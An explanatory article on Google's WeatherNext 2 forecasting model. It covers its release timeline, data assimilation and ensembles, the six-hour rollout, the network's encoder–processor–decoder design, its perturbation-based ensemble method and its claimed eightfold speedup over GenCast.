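# WeatherNext 2: Google's AI weather forecasting model

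## What Google announced and how weather forecasts are made

WeatherNext 2 is a global weather forecasting model from Google Research and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It is a neural network that learned how weather develops from records of past weather. From a single description of the current atmosphere, it produces many different forecasts of the next 15 days. Google put the model into operation in October 2025 and announced it on 17 November 2025. In the announcement, the company said it had used the technology to upgrade the forecasts in Search, in its Gemini assistant and on Pixel phones.

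Google announced in *WeatherNext 2* (2025) that the model "can generate forecasts 8x faster and with resolution up to 1-hour" and surpasses its previous WeatherNext model on 99.9% of variables and lead times. Resolution here means spacing in time, not on the map. Variables are quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity, and lead time is how far ahead a forecast looks, in this case up to 15 days.

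Google says in its technical specification that the model is eight times faster than WeatherNext Gen, the company's previous model. It did not name that baseline in the announcement. The speed and accuracy figures therefore both compare one Google model with another. Google gave only a rough comparison with physics-based forecasting, saying that each forecast takes under a minute on a single TPU (Google's own machine-learning chip), while a physics-based forecast would take hours on a supercomputer. Later sections test all three claims against the research papers, Google's documentation and outside evaluations.

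The model reached the public in stages:

- June 2025: Google opened Weather Lab, a website that shows its experimental cyclone forecasts beside those of physics-based models. As Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) describes, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center were by then seeing the predictions live. In the same month Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, set out the Functional Generative Network (FGN), the method behind WeatherNext 2.
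- October 2025: WeatherNext 2 went into operation.
- 17 November 2025: Google announced it.
- 6 August 2026: Google released the code and the trained weights of WeatherNext 2 and of WeatherNext Cyclones, the version for tropical storms, as Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) records.
- 3 September 2026: Google announced a successor in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), and WeatherNext 3 became the flagship.

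Google's developer documentation gives a different date for WeatherNext 2, June 2025, which is the month of the research paper. It lists WeatherNext 3 under August 2026. The forecasts Google publishes come from an operational model derived from the one in the paper, and Google warns users of its data catalogue that the accuracy of the two may not match exactly.

### From observations to a forecast

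The established way to forecast the weather is numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. According to the IBM meteorologist James Burn, Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a version of this in 1922, before electronic computers. He wanted to fill an amphitheatre with mathematicians, each of whom would solve the equations of fluid motion for one part of the map and pass the results to those working on the neighbouring parts. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, produced its first operational computer forecast in 1965.

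WeatherNext 2 depends on data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs its own global forecasts. Google trained the model on the centre's records of past weather, starts each forecast from the centre's data, and uses the same data to score the results.

A forecast begins with observations. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to the forecasting system. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellites detect radiation, and meteorologists infer temperature and humidity from the wavelengths that different gases absorb and emit.

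Even 60 million observations leave large parts of the atmosphere unmeasured, particularly over oceans and at high altitude, and every instrument has some error. Forecasters fill the gaps by taking a forecast made a few hours earlier and adjusting it towards the new observations, a procedure called data assimilation. The size of the adjustment depends on how much they trust the forecast and the observations. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature at one spot at 10 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12 degrees, with a typical error of 2. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives 10.4 degrees, much closer to the forecast because the forecast is more precise.

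ECMWF does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once, using a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation. The computer repeatedly adjusts the starting conditions of the short forecast until the forecast agrees more closely with observations from different places and times. The adjustments have to be consistent with physical laws, so correcting the pressure in one place also adjusts the wind around it to match. The result is the analysis, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation defines as the best possible estimate of the current state of the Earth system.

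The computer then divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. In the configuration that ECMWF (2025) describes, the points are 9 km apart horizontally on 137 levels, for a total of more than 800 million points. The computer uses physical equations to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change at each point over a short interval, then starts the next calculation from the new values. Each step covers only a few minutes, according to the Met Office's *Using a computer model to make a forecast*. At ten minutes a step, a 15-day forecast would take 2,160 steps.

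Some processes are too small for the grid to represent. A shower may be only a few kilometres across, and no global model tracks individual raindrops. Modellers use simplified formulas, called parametrisations, to estimate the combined effect of these processes on each grid box. Because the formulas are approximations, they introduce errors into the forecast even when the starting state is good.

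Meteorologists usually describe height in such data by air pressure instead of metres. Pressure falls with altitude, so each pressure level corresponds to an approximate height. The 1,000 hectopascal (hPa) level is close to sea level, and the 500 hPa level is at about 5.5 km, with roughly half of the air below it. WeatherNext 2 predicts values at 13 pressure levels, from 1,000 hPa up to 50 hPa in the stratosphere, as well as quantities at the surface. A typical item in the accuracy tables is "temperature at 850 hPa, five days ahead", which specifies a variable, a pressure level and a lead time.

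### Small errors and ensembles

No analysis is exact, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, a slight change in the starting conditions can lead to a very different outcome. Errors compound because each step of the calculation starts from the result of the previous one. At a hypothetical rate of doubling every two days, an error would be 32 times as large after ten days.

Errors also grow at uneven rates. Buizza and Richardson, in *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*, recall that early forecasters saw some situations in which errors stayed small for a long time and others in which even a one-day forecast was wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s, meteorologists looked for a way to tell these situations apart in advance. The only workable method was to run the forecast many times from slightly different starting points and see how far the results diverged. Such a set of forecasts for the same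 period is called an ensemble, and each forecast in it is a member.

In the 1980s, ECMWF tried to make an ensemble by adding random noise to the analysis, but the forecasts stayed too similar to reveal much about the possible futures. It had more success with disturbances chosen because they grow fastest over a set period, and it issued its first operational ensemble in 1992. The present system, ENS, consists of one control forecast from the unperturbed analysis and 50 others. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles explains that each of the 50 has a slightly altered start and a slightly altered model, since both are uncertain. AI ensembles, including Google's, are usually compared with ENS.

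If a damaging storm has a 10% chance of striking a coast in six days, a single forecast will most likely show no storm, because that is the most likely outcome. A port or power company that sees only this forecast has no reason to prepare. In an ensemble of 50 forecasts, about five will show the storm, and forecasters can estimate the 10% chance from the count. If each forecast is a fair draw from the possible futures, the chance that all 50 miss the storm is about 0.5%.

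Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012, is a real example of such an early warning. Training slides from ECMWF (2013) show that the ensemble gave a 25% probability of a severe wind storm in the north-eastern United States nine and a half days before landfall, two days before Sandy formed. Individual members still disagreed about the storm's path in a later run, started on 25 October. The slides describe Sandy as "caught" too late in one member and as having "escaped" in another. Either forecast alone would have given a poor idea of the danger.

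A useful probability forecast must be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster who quoted the long-run average for the season every day would be calibrated and still no help. A forecast should therefore also be sharp, with the ensemble's members as close together as the real uncertainty permits. One practical check is that, over many forecasts, the typical spread among the members should equal the typical error of their average. If the spread is too small, the ensemble is overconfident.

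The number of members in an ensemble matters most for rare events. Buizza and Richardson report that going from 10 members to about 50 clearly improves forecasts of large-scale weather, and that further increases have a smaller effect on average but can still help with rare events. An event with a 1% chance will be absent from all 50 members of an ideal ensemble about 60% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 would almost always include it. In numerical weather prediction, every extra member requires another full run of the model, and a centre has perhaps an hour to produce them all before the forecast starts to lose its value. Forecasting centres have therefore had to choose between more members and a finer grid. A model that makes one forecast in a minute on one chip largely removes that constraint, which is why Google emphasised "hundreds" of scenarios in its announcement.

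### Learning from past weather

A learned model such as WeatherNext 2 replaces the equations with a neural network. During training, the network takes a past state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. A computer compares the prediction with the record of what came next, adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the error, and repeats this across decades of weather. The network learns whatever patterns help it predict, without being programmed with the laws of motion. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced one of Google's earlier models, gives the main argument for the approach, which is that physics-based forecasting improves with more computing power but cannot directly use the historical record to improve the model.

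That record has to be complete and consistent. Raw observations have gaps, and archived analyses mix real changes in the weather with changes in the software, because forecasting centres upgrade their systems every year or so. ECMWF solved this by reprocessing the old observations with one fixed system, which produces a reanalysis. Its current reanalysis, ERA5, uses a system that the centre ran for its daily forecasts in 2016. ERA5 supplied most of the training data for WeatherNext 2.

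ERA5 is not available in real time, so Google starts live forecasts from a second dataset, HRES-fc0, which consists of analyses from the systems ECMWF has run operationally since 2016. HRES was ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, and "fc0" stands for its hour zero, the state the forecast started from. Alet and colleagues trained their network on ERA5 first, then adjusted it on the smaller HRES-fc0 set to fit the data it receives in daily use. They also scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0.

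The name HRES is still used, but ECMWF stopped running it as a separate forecast in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) explains that an earlier upgrade had already made HRES identical to the control member of the ensemble. ECMWF still produces the analysis behind HRES and uses it to start both its physics-based model and its own AI model.

Physics therefore remains part of the process. Dance (2025), of the University of Reading, points out that ECMWF's AI and physics-based systems both need a starting state made by data assimilation. WeatherNext 2 needs one too. Alet and colleagues take the assimilation step "as a given", and that step works partly from a physics-based forecast. WeatherNext 2 is fast at the forecasting that comes afterward.

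Learned models also introduced the problem of blurred forecasts. A network trained to give a single answer with the smallest possible error does best by predicting something close to the average of all possible outcomes. If the storm with the 10% chance would bring winds of 30 metres per second, and an ordinary day brings 10, the average is 12. A forecast of 12 scores well over many cases but describes neither the storm nor the ordinary day. Physics-based models do not blur in this way, because each run follows one possible course of events. To warn of storms, an AI model must also produce separate, definite scenarios, in proportion to their likelihood.

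### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 2

GraphCast, Google's first widely noticed weather model, had this limitation. It made one forecast at a time, covering ten days on a 0.25-degree grid (about 28 km at the equator) in under a minute. Google later included it in its WeatherNext family as WeatherNext Graph. According to the GraphCast paper, the model significantly outperformed the most accurate operational single-forecast system on 90% of 1,380 test targets. This was strong evidence that a network could learn to forecast from reanalysis alone, but it did not show whether one could also learn how uncertain a forecast is.

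GenCast, which Google dates to December 2024, addressed forecast uncertainty. It is a diffusion model, a type better known for generating images. It starts with random noise and refines it over several passes into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise produces a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts forms an ensemble. Alet and colleagues call GenCast the first model to clearly outperform ENS. Google then adjusted GenCast on HRES-fc0 for daily use and named that version WeatherNext Gen, which it used as the baseline for evaluating WeatherNext 2.

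GenCast's repeated passes made it slower than other AI models, and Alet and colleagues also found its design hard to adapt to data that isn't on a regular grid, such as records of individual storms. Google's earlier models had learned from coarse historical data and predicted the strength of cyclones poorly. *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025), a post on Google's own blog, acknowledges that hurricane forecasters did not fully trust them. WeatherNext 2 still produces an ensemble, but it generates the different forecasts by randomly perturbing the network itself and needs only one pass for each step forward in time.

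## From one weather state to a 15-day forecast

Each pass of the network predicts the weather six hours ahead, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 passes. Only the first pass takes all its input from ECMWF's data. Later passes increasingly use the network's own predictions.

### Sixty steps of six hours

For a forecast that starts at 12:00 on a Monday, the network takes two descriptions of the atmosphere, the analyses for 06:00 and 12:00, and calculates the state at 18:00. The software then runs the network again on the 12:00 analysis and the predicted 18:00 state to get the state at midnight. This repeats until 12:00 on the Tuesday 15 days after the start, for a total of 60 steps. From the third step onward, both inputs are earlier predictions. A long forecast made this way is called a rollout.

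Alet and colleagues express the procedure as a formula. Let X⁰ be the state at the start, X⁻¹ the state six hours before, and X¹ to Xᵀ the states to come, with T equal to 60. Then:

$$p(X^{1:T}\mid X^{0},X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^{t}\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2})$$

The left side is the probability of one complete 15-day course of weather, given the two starting states. The right side is the product of 60 probabilities, one for each new state given the two before it. For example, if a storm has a 50% chance of forming by tonight and, if it forms, a 40% chance of reaching the coast by morning, the chance of both is 20%. The formula applies the same rule to whole maps of the atmosphere. It assumes that once the last two states are known, older ones don't help predict the next.

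At each step, the network produces one possible next state without calculating these probabilities explicitly. A random perturbation of the network determines which state it produces. A sequence of sixty states forms one ensemble member, and repeating the process with different perturbations produces another.

A physics-based model needs only one starting state because its description of the atmosphere is complete enough for the equations to continue. Google's models use a much less detailed description. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for supplying two states, and reports that two worked better than one in practice. A second state also shows how conditions are changing, such as whether a surface pressure of 1,000 hPa has fallen from 1,008 or risen from 992 over the past six hours.

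GenCast used 12-hour steps because of how ECMWF made ERA5. ECMWF combined observations in 12-hour windows, so two ERA5 states six hours apart sometimes come from the same window and sometimes from different ones. Price and colleagues found that changes within a window vary less than changes from one window to the next. A model with six-hour steps would have to learn both patterns, whereas a 12-hour step always reaches a new window. Alet and colleagues still chose six-hour steps for WeatherNext 2. Its final training data, HRES-fc0, may make this easier because each analysis uses observations from within three hours of its own time and neighbouring windows do not overlap.

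A six-hour step is much longer than the steps in numerical weather prediction, which last minutes. The network can take such long steps because it learned from states six hours apart and does not have to calculate what happens in between. Errors still build up from step to step, so Google ended the training with short rollouts.

### What each state contains

A state is a stack of world maps, with one map for each quantity at each height. The version in the 2025 paper by Alet and colleagues uses these:

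| Quantity | Where | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Geopotential (in effect, the height of the pressure level) | 13 pressure levels | Input and output |
| Temperature | 13 pressure levels | Input and output |
| Specific humidity (water vapour as a share of the air's mass) | 13 pressure levels | Input and output |
| Eastward wind | 13 pressure levels | Input and output |
| Northward wind | 13 pressure levels | Input and output |
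| Vertical air motion | 13 pressure levels | Input and output |
| Temperature at 2 metres | Surface | Input and output |
| Eastward wind at 10 metres | Surface | Input and output |
| Northward wind at 10 metres | Surface | Input and output |
| Air pressure adjusted to sea level | Surface | Input and output |
| Sea surface temperature | Surface | Input and output |
| Total precipitation over six hours | Surface | Output only |
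| Terrain height, land or sea, latitude, longitude | Surface | Fixed input |
| Local time of day, time of year | Whole globe | Input from the clock |

Six quantities at 13 levels make 78 maps, and the six predicted surface quantities bring the total to 84. Each map has a value every 0.25 degrees, with 1,440 points around each circle of latitude and 721 rows from pole to pole, or 1,038,240 points. The 84 maps together contain 87,212,160 numbers for every six-hour step. A full 15-day forecast contains about 5.2 billion numbers, and the 64-member ensemble that Google publishes contains about 335 billion.

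Precipitation is the only weather quantity in the table that the network predicts but never receives as input. Alet and colleagues left it out of the input because it is a total built up over time. At hour zero of an ECMWF forecast that total is still zero, so a live forecast would have no useful value to start from. Rain that has already fallen in a forecast can therefore affect later steps only through other quantities, such as the humidity left in the air.

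The list also leaves out clouds, sunshine, snow cover and soil moisture. The network may capture some of their effects through the quantities it has. For instance, humid air at a given temperature and height often means cloud. But a solar farm operator cannot read a sunshine forecast directly from the output.

The published product differs slightly from the model in the paper. Google lists eight surface variables instead of six, adding eastward and northward wind at 100 metres, close to the height of many wind turbines. This brings each step to 86 maps, or about 89 million numbers. The weights Google released for this version also produce a set of cyclone measurements. The software does not feed these measurements, or precipitation, back into the next step.

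The extra 100-metre winds probably have little effect on how well the paper's accuracy results apply to the product. Google had trained GenCast with these winds but left them out of WeatherNext Cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that including them had very little effect on the other variables.

### Inside the network

The network has three parts. An encoder transfers the weather from the latitude-longitude grid to a coarser mesh of points. A processor computes how the weather at different points interacts. A decoder then transfers the result back to the grid.

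The mesh is there partly because a latitude-longitude grid fits a sphere badly. Points that are 28 km apart from west to east at the equator are only 14 km apart at 60 degrees north, and all 1,440 points in the top row lie at the North Pole. The mesh spreads its points almost evenly. Its construction starts with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Joining the midpoints of each triangle's sides splits it into four smaller triangles, and the new corners move outward onto the surface of the sphere. After six rounds, the mesh has 40,962 points, roughly 120 km apart. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, give the same number for the successor's mesh. (The GenCast paper has 41,162, which does not match the geometry.)

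The mesh also makes the calculation much smaller, because it has only about one point for every 25 grid points. Interactions between distant places take the most computation, and the network calculates them only on the mesh.

**Encoder.** The encoder first converts the roughly 170 values at each grid point, which come from the two input states and the fixed maps, into a list of 768 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, so none has a preset meaning such as "temperature". The encoder then passes information to the mesh with a graph neural network, a type of network that works on points joined by links. For each link, a small calculation combines the numbers at the grid point with its position relative to the mesh point. The network then adds up the results at each mesh point. About 1.6 million links run from the grid to the mesh, or around 40 for each mesh point. In GenCast,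 the calculation for each link also used the numbers at the receiving mesh point. Alet and colleagues removed this input, which saved computing time and memory with no loss of performance.

**Processor.** The processor is a graph transformer with 24 layers. It updates each mesh point using information from other mesh points, much as the transformer in a language model updates each word using other words in the text. In every layer, the network compares the 768 numbers at a point with those at its neighbours to calculate how much weight to give each neighbour. It then takes a weighted average and uses it to update the point's numbers. It does this with six sets of weights at once, so a point can combine several kinds of information, perhaps pressure to the west and moisture to the south. The weights depend on the current weather, so the direction that most influences a point can change from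 day to day.

The word "graph" refers to the limit on which points can interact. In one layer, a mesh point draws only on points within 32 links of it, a distance of roughly 3,800 km. This means comparing it with about 3,170 points instead of all 40,962, which cuts the number of comparisons to about one-thirteenth. Air in a fast jet stream, moving at 100 metres per second, covers 2,160 km in a six-hour step, well within the limit. Each layer starts from the results of the one before, so influence can spread further over several layers, and six are enough to connect opposite sides of the Earth.

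**Decoder.** Each grid point lies inside one triangle of the mesh and receives information from the triangle's three corners, through about 3.1 million links in total. The mesh points are 120 km apart, so the mesh alone could not restore detail at 28 km. Rasp and colleagues describe how WeatherNext 3, which has the same three-part structure, carries that detail separately. Its encoder keeps a set of numbers for every grid point, and its decoder adds the information from the mesh to them.

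The last stage converts the decoder's output into forecast values. For most quantities, the network predicts the change since the latest input state, measured in units of a typical change for that quantity. Suppose the temperature at one point is 12 degrees, a typical six-hour change there is 4 degrees, and the output is −0.5. The software multiplies −0.5 by 4 and adds the result to 12, for a forecast of 10 degrees. Google used this approach in GenCast, and the software for running the released weights of WeatherNext 2 includes the same step. Common units are useful because the raw scales differ enormously, from a few thousandths for specific humidity to six figures for geopotential high in the atmosphere. Precipitation is again an exception in GenCast. The network predicts the total instead of the change, because the last period's rain is a poor starting point for predicting the next.

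Alet and colleagues report that the network has about 180 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. By the usual formula for a transformer of its dimensions, about 170 million of these are in the processor. GenCast had about 57 million parameters in total, with 16 processor layers and 512 numbers per point. The network can produce 87 million outputs per step with relatively few parameters because it applies the same ones at every point on the globe. It can distinguish Paris from Tokyo only by the weather, terrain and position it receives as input.

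WeatherNext 2 consists of four such networks, which Google trained separately. Each ensemble member uses one of the four for all 60 steps.

### Where hourly forecasts were available

The process described so far does not produce the hourly forecasts that Google advertised in November 2025. In the same announcement, Google offered ready-made forecast data in Earth Engine and BigQuery, and an early-access programme for customers who wanted to run the model themselves on Google Cloud.

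Google provides the ready-made data at six-hour intervals, not hourly. Open-Meteo, a weather data provider that redistributes the forecasts, likewise describes 60 steps, from 6 to 360 hours ahead. These steps are still shorter than the 12-hour steps of WeatherNext Gen.

A forecast with six-hour steps can miss changes that happen between them. If a town's temperature is 24 degrees at noon and 22 at 18:00, a straight line between the two gives 23 degrees at 15:00, when the real peak may have been 26. A squall that arrives at 14:00 and leaves by 16:00 may not appear in the winds. Its rain would be included in the six-hour total, but the total wouldn't show when it fell.

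Hourly output was available through the second route. In the specifications for custom runs on Google Cloud, Google gives the resolution as "Down to 1 hour" and adds that only some variables are available at that spacing. There are 13:

- temperature at 2 metres, sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature
- eastward and northward wind at 10 metres, at 100 metres and at the 1,000 hPa level
- temperature and geopotential at 300 and 500 hPa

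The remaining variables, including precipitation and humidity, are available only at six-hour intervals. The hourly option is therefore useful to a wind farm operator, but it doesn't show which hour it will rain.

According to Google's *Working with the model on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a standard run writes a six-hourly file, and users must tick a box before starting to get a second, hourly file. Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* adds that the company must first approve the customer's project.

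Rasp and colleagues explain that WeatherNext 2 first makes its six-hourly forecast, and a separate model with the same architecture but different parameters then fills in the hours between. A single model could instead move forward one hour at a time, but a 15-day forecast would then need 360 steps instead of 60. Clare, Gahlen and colleagues (2026), who built a similar system for filling in the hours of ECMWF's AI forecasts, note in *HourGlass* that hourly stepping also lets errors accumulate and causes inconsistencies over time. With a separate model, an error in the hourly detail does not feed into later days.

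This second network needed different training data because ECMWF's operational analyses exist only every six hours. Google's specifications list HRES-fc1to5, which refers to hours one to five of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. The hourly network therefore learned to fill the gaps from short physics-based forecasts, and may have learned any errors those forecasts make between analysis times.

Google listed the hourly option in the specifications by May 2026, but the documentation doesn't include a start date, so it is unclear whether the first early-access customers had it in November 2025. It is also unclear whether anyone outside Google's cloud service can use it. Google's list of openly released models includes a full-resolution version, a smaller one and the cyclone models, but no hourly network.

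WeatherNext 2 offers hourly forecasts of 13 variables through a restricted service, but the dataset that most users receive does not have the claimed hourly resolution. Alet and colleagues tested the other two headline claims, on speed and on accuracy relative to GenCast, without the network that fills in the hours. They measured the eightfold gain in speed on a model with six-hour steps, and producing hourly forecasts takes extra computation.

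## How the model produces many scenarios, and why it is fast

A neural network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, so 64 runs of one network from one analysis would produce 64 identical forecasts. To get different forecasts, Google trained four versions of the network, and at every six-hour step the software makes a small random change to the version it is running. Each forecast still needs only one pass through a network per step, which is the main reason WeatherNext 2 is faster than GenCast.

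### Two kinds of uncertainty

Alet and colleagues chose these methods to represent two kinds of uncertainty. The first, epistemic uncertainty, concerns what the model has not learned. The historical record is limited and training is imperfect, so several networks could fit past weather about equally well but produce different forecasts for next week. More data or better training would reduce these differences.

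Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing from the inputs, so more training cannot remove it. The network receives values only every 28 km. Those values might be the same on two summer afternoons even though a thunderstorm is forming between the grid points on one of them, and the same input can therefore lead to different weather. In their replies to the referees of their cyclone paper, Alet and colleagues add that chaos amplifies such small differences as the forecast goes on.

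Running several networks shows how much the forecast depends on chance differences in their training. Random changes within a single network represent the different outcomes that can follow from the same input.

### Four separately trained networks

The four networks have the same design, but each began training from different random parameters and ended with different ones. In theory, a forecaster would allow for uncertainty about the model by combining the forecasts of every possible network:

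$$p(X^{1:T}\mid X^{\le 0},\mathcal{D})=\int p(X^{1:T}\mid X^{\le 0},\mathcal{M})\,p(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\mathcal{M}$$

Here 𝓓 is the training data, 𝓜 is one possible network, and p(𝓜 | 𝓓) is how plausible that network is, given the data. The integral adds up the forecasts of all possible networks, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Nobody can compute this integral for networks with 180 million parameters, so Alet and colleagues roughly approximate it with four equally weighted networks, a common technique called a deep ensemble. Each network supplies the same number of members.

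It is unclear how much of the model's accuracy comes from having four networks instead of one. Alet and colleagues tested a reduced version with a single network, which matched GenCast in size and used the same 12-hour steps. Its probability forecasts had 4% less error than GenCast's on average, while the full model's had 6.5% less. But the full model also has larger networks and shorter steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the three extra networks.

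### Thirty-two random numbers at each step

Within each network, the variety comes from a random change to the parameters. Alet and colleagues write it as:

$$\theta=\theta^{*}+\Delta\cdot\varepsilon$$

- θ* is the network's central set of parameters, which it would use if there were no randomness.
- ε is a list of 32 random numbers. Each comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1.
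- Δ is a matrix, or table of numbers, that converts the 32 random numbers into changes to the parameters.
- θ is the resulting set of parameters, which the network uses for one step of one member.

Training sets both θ* and Δ. Once it is over, only ε changes.

Suppose a toy network has one random number and two parameters, with central values of 2.0 and 5.0 and entries in Δ of 0.3 and −0.1. If the random number is 1, the parameters become 2.3 and 4.9. If it is −2, they become 1.4 and 5.2. The size of the change is random, but the two parameters always move in opposite directions and in the same proportion. Training can therefore find combinations of changes that turn one plausible forecast into another. Separate noise in each of 180 million parameters would have no such pattern.

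Writing the formula this way also makes training possible. The random draw is separate from the numbers that training adjusts, so a computer can hold the draw fixed and calculate how a small change in θ* or Δ would change the forecast. Statisticians call this the reparameterisation trick.

The software applies the random change through the normalisation layers throughout the encoder, processor and decoder, rather than storing a matrix with a row for every parameter. A normalisation layer keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It takes the list of numbers at one point, usually 768 of them, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a scale and adds a shift. In WeatherNext 2, these scales and shifts depend on the random draw, whereas in an ordinary network they stay the same once training ends.

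At each step, the software draws 32 random numbers and multiplies them by a single matrix to get 32 new ones. (Alet and colleagues added this matrix as an implementation detail and later found that it seemed to help training.) Every normalisation layer receives the same 32 new numbers and calculates its own scales and shifts from them. The network then makes its forecast as usual.

Changing a scale has the same effect as changing the parameters that come after it. If a layer multiplies a number by a scale of 1.1 and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 2, the result is the same as using a weight of 2.2 with no scale. The formula can therefore describe the method as a change to the network's parameters.

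Within each layer, the scales and shifts are the same at every point on the globe, but their effect depends on the local weather. Suppose one of the normalised numbers is 1.5 at a point near Iceland and −0.5 at a point near Fiji. A draw that produces a scale of 1.1 and a shift of 0.2 changes these to 1.85 and −0.35. Another draw, with a scale of 0.9 and a shift of −0.1, gives 1.25 and −0.55. The second draw's result is lower than the first's by 0.6 near Iceland and by 0.2 near Fiji.

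All 87 million numbers in the predicted state thus depend on the same 32 random draws, which helps keep the weather map coherent, as the next section explains. A complete 15-day member of WeatherNext 2 uses 1,920 random numbers, 32 for each of its 60 steps. GenCast instead starts each step with a random value for every number in its output, about 87 million of them, and adds more noise along the way.

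Physics-based ensembles use a similar technique called stochastic physics, in which modellers randomly vary parameters inside the forecasting model. In WeatherNext 2, training determines the pattern and typical size of the variation.

### How two members diverge

Two members, A and B, use the same network and start at 12:00 on a Monday with the same inputs, the analyses for 06:00 and 12:00. The software draws a separate set of 32 random numbers for each member, so their predictions for 18:00 differ slightly. In a hypothetical case, A predicts a pressure of 1,001 hPa at the centre of a young Atlantic storm, and B predicts 1,002 hPa.

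For the midnight forecast, the members still share the 12:00 analysis, but each also uses its own prediction for 18:00. The software draws new random numbers for each member. At the third step, which predicts 06:00 on Tuesday, A and B no longer have any input in common. They would now drift apart even if all their later draws were the same, because the atmosphere is chaotic and the network has learned to reproduce its behaviour, but the new draws add to the difference. By Friday, A might have a deep storm approaching Ireland, while in B the storm has faded at sea.

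A third member that used another of the four networks would differ from A at the first step even with the same 32 random numbers, because each network has its own θ* and Δ. Repeating a run with the same network, start and random numbers should give the same forecast. The software for the weights that Google released can generate each member's random numbers from a seed, so a user can recreate a particular scenario.

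WeatherNext 2's ensemble members all start from the same unperturbed analysis, unlike those of ENS. A referee of the cyclone paper questioned how the method could represent uncertainty about the starting state. Alet and colleagues agreed that the method does not sample that uncertainty and corrected their text.

Experiments with GenCast suggest that this omission makes forecasts somewhat worse. Price and colleagues found that GenCast worked relatively well when every member started from the same conditions, but beyond the shortest lead times it did best when they perturbed those conditions using differences between the members of an ensemble of ECMWF analyses. The way WeatherNext 2 is trained suggests that its random changes may make up for part of this loss. Its training data consists of imperfect analyses, so the network can learn to spread its forecasts more widely to allow for errors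 in them.

Varying only the starting state is not enough to get a good ensemble from a learned model. Price and colleagues made an ensemble from GraphCast, which has no randomness of its own, by perturbing its starting states. This ensemble was consistently overconfident and outperformed ENS on only 27% of targets, while GenCast outperformed ENS on 97.4%. Part of the difference is that GraphCast's forecasts are blurred, and changing the starting state does not fix that.

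### Why GenCast takes more passes

GenCast needs many passes because of how a diffusion model learns. During training, Price and colleagues added random noise to real weather data and had the network estimate the clean data. Like GraphCast, a network trained this way outputs an average of the possibilities, which is a blurred map when the noise is strong.

The software removes the noise gradually to get a sharp forecast. It begins with noise about 80 times as strong as a typical 12-hour change in the weather. The network estimates the clean result, the software removes some of the noise, and the network makes a new estimate from what remains. As the noise falls, fewer outcomes are consistent with the map, and the estimates converge on one. Price and colleagues used 20 of these refinements for each forecast step. Each refinement takes two passes through the network except the last, which takes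 one, for a total of 39.

WeatherNext 2 produces a sharp state in one pass because its training directly rewards distinct scenarios. The random numbers enter the network through the same kind of normalisation layer that GenCast uses to supply the noise level.

| | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a forecast step | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Steps in 15 days | 30 | 60 |
| Network passes per step | 39 | 1 |
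| Network passes per member | 1,170 | 60 |
| Parameters in one network | About 57 million | About 180 million |
| Reported time per member | About 8 minutes | Just under 1 minute |
| Implied time per pass | About 0.4 seconds | About 1 second |

WeatherNext 2 needs about 20 times fewer passes than GenCast, but Alet and colleagues report that it is only eight times faster. From these figures, we can infer that each pass takes about 2.4 times as long, which fits the newer network's larger size.

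The comparison is approximate because both times are rounded and the chips may differ. Alet and colleagues used a TPU v5p, but Price and colleagues say only that they used a "TPUv5".

WeatherNext 2 produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast while predicting twice as many states, so it is about 16 times faster per state. If Google had kept GenCast's network size and 12-hour steps, going from 39 passes to one could have made the model nearly 39 times faster. Google instead used much of the saved computation to run a larger network and take shorter steps.

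Google's claim of an eightfold speedup over GenCast is credible for the time taken to produce one six-hourly forecast, given the number of passes each model runs. The claim does not cover training.

### What it takes to run and train the model

Besides the timing in their 2025 paper, Alet and colleagues report that the cyclone version takes about one minute per member on a TPU v5p. In their replies to referees, they give about two minutes in one answer and just under one minute in another. The published figures are all about one minute.

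Members do not depend on one another, so different chips can produce them at the same time. With 64 chips, a 64-member ensemble takes about a minute. On one chip, it would take about an hour, compared with eight and a half hours for GenCast at its reported speed. These estimates exclude the time to load the starting data and save the results.

The model can also run on other hardware. According to instructions for using the weights that Google released, one member needs roughly 50 gigabytes of memory, and one pass took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU). At that rate, a single 15-day member would take more than an hour and a half. A smaller cyclone model with a 1-degree grid needs only 20 to 25 seconds per member on an older TPU v4, according to Alet and colleagues, who offer it as a demonstration and not as a substitute for the full model.

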